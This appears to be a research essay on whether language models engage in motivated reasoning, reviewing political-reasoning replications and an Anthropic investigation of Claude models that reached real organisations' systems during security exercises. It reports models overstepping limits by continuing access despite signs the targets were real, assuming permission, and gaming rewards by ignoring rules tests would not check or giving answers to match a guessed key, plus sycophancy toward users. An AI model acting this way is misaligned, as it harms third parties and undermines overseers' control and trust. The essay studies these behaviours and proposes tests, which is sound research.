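*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models without assigning them an identity. It repeated four studies of political reasoning that had originally involved 8,558 people. In one, researchers told some participants that they would have to justify their party affiliation, which pushed their opinions towards their party's position. No model's results strongly matched the human ones. Several models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, often declined to give an opinion, which left gaps in the test. Still, the results fit the idea that models imitate motivated reasoning, since a reminder of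 party loyalty should have little effect on a model until a prompt gives it a party. The paper cites earlier studies in which assigned identities biased models in ways that resemble motivated reasoning.

One way to check is to tell a model to drop its character and judge the same evidence again. If its judgment returned to normal, it had probably been acting. Lei and colleagues came close to this by telling GPT-4o to judge arguments only on their logic, which reduced the bias more than their other two remedies. But this doesn't show whether GPT-4o had been acting, because some people also reason with less bias when researchers tell them to set their beliefs aside.

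### Models that discounted signs of reality

A more serious case involves models with no assigned identity. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained access to real organisations' computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told that everything was a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic at first attributed their behaviour to treating what they found there as part of the exercise. In September, after a longer investigation, it concluded that their reasoning had also been biased towards carrying on.

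The main evidence concerns Claude Mythos 5. Investigators showed fresh copies of the model each piece of information it had received during an exercise, one at a time and without the rest of the conversation. The copies judged that 79 per cent of these pieces came from real systems, but during the exercise the model had clearly recognised signs of reality at only 1 per cent of its steps. The difference was smaller for an unreleased research model, whose fresh copies judged 66 per cent of the evidence to be real, compared with 31 per cent during the exercise.

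Anthropic also replayed the exercise after telling the research model that it could end the task without penalty if a fault had made it impossible. The model gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its original target had shut down. In the original exercise, it had gone looking for other targets and persuaded itself that it was inside a replica of the internet. We would expect this difference if a motive was shaping its reasoning, because the model had argued for the conclusion that let it continue, and it needed that conclusion less when it was free to stop.

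The simplest alternative explanation is that the models believed their instructions. Suppose a piece of evidence is 20 times as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. A fresh copy that starts at 50 per cent should conclude that the system is 95 per cent likely to be real. A model that trusts its instructions, and so starts at 1 in 1,000, should put the chance at only 2 per cent. Both would be reading the evidence correctly. The fresh copies had not seen the instructions, so the difference between 79 per cent and 1 per cent doesn't prove bias.

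But enough evidence should outweigh trust in the instructions. After three independent pieces of evidence this strong, even the trusting model should put the chance that the environment is real at 89 per cent, and the exercises lasted many hours, which gave it time to collect that much evidence. The pieces might not be independent, since a sufficiently good replica would produce all of them, but it seems unlikely that anyone would replicate the whole internet for one exercise.

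Another explanation is habit, which would not require the model to favour any conclusion. Many of the environments in which Claude models train really are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one will usually be right. Models also tend to continue whatever they have been doing. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of which systems were part of the task, Claude Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40 per cent if it had taken three more turns since the reminder.

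Some of the results fit recklessness better than motivated reasoning. At one point in the exercise, adding signs that the target was real raised the share of replays in which Claude Mythos 5 said that it might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. But the model went ahead about as often as before, and only an explicit statement that the system was real made it abandon that approach. In Kunda's account, people need to justify a conclusion before they can accept it. A model that says its target might be real and continues anyway doesn't seem to need that justification. In a separate exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. Evidence about whether the target was real made no difference to what it did, but a notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which it used the target's systems from about 69 to 23 per cent.

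The evidence from training is mixed too. Anthropic looked for milder forms of biased reasoning in Claude Mythos 5's training episodes. They appeared in 3.4 per cent of episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0 per cent late in it, so the rewards don't seem to have strengthened the habit overall. In 42 per cent of the flagged episodes, the model argued that it could ignore a rule because the tests would not check it. In another 16 per cent, it guessed which answer the key contained. For example, it worked out that an answer was 7 and then gave 6. The model was responding to a reward, much like someone guessing on a test that doesn't penalise errors. This isn't motivated reasoning, because the model still thought the answer was 7.

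But changing the rewards did change the bias. Anthropic trained another version of Claude Mythos 5, starting from halfway through its training and adding more tasks that taught it to respect limits. Some of these tasks were impossible, and the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the halfway version averaged about 5.2, the released model 4.1 and the version with the extra tasks 2.8. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2. Rewards can evidently reduce this kind of reasoning, but the extra tasks may have made the model more cautious about acting and left its interpretation of the evidence unchanged.

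### A test for a slant that comes from rewards

To separate a motive from trust in the instructions, researchers need to measure how much weight a model gives to a piece of evidence, apart from what it believed beforehand:

weight of evidence = odds after seeing it ÷ odds before seeing it

Telling a model "this is a simulation" lowers its starting odds that the system is real. It shouldn't change how much weight the model gives a clue, provided the clue is still as likely as before both in a real system and in a simulation. If the model is motivated to reach a particular conclusion, that weight will probably change.

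Researchers could give copies of a model the same instructions and records from a computer system, and ask each copy for the probability that the system is real before and after every clue. Concluding that the system is real would end the task without a reward for one group and earn full marks for another. If both groups multiplied their odds by 20 after a clue, their trust in the instructions would be enough to explain a low final estimate. If the first group multiplied its odds by only 4 while the second multiplied them by 20, the reward would have affected how the first group interpreted the evidence.

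Promising a model marks in a prompt might only make it role-play, so a better version of the experiment would train two copies under different rewards and then show both the same records. Anthropic's experiments come close, but they measured whether a model stopped and how biased its reasoning looked, not how much weight it gave each clue. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) also changed what training rewarded. Models trained on goals that conflicted with a set of written principles later misread or played down those principles, and did so more as their disobedience increased. This is evidence that rewards can bias how a model interprets a rule, but not necessarily how it weighs a fact.

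Researchers could change the role instead of the reward. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) cites studies in which legal professionals found the same evidence more credible when it helped their side. A model could read the same records twice, once as a contestant who wants to finish the exercise and once as an inspector who has to decide whether it is safe. If it gave the records different weight in each role, that would show that the role mattered, but the model might only be imitating how people in those roles think. The reward experiment avoids that problem if both copies of the model have the same role.

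A similar comparison would help to explain why models agree with users. In one conversation, the user states an opinion. In another, the user attributes the same opinion to a stranger and says they have no view themselves. If the model treats the opinion as evidence, its answer should shift by about the same amount in both conversations, provided that neither person seems better informed. If the answer shifts only when the opinion is the user's, the model has probably learned to please the person it is answering.
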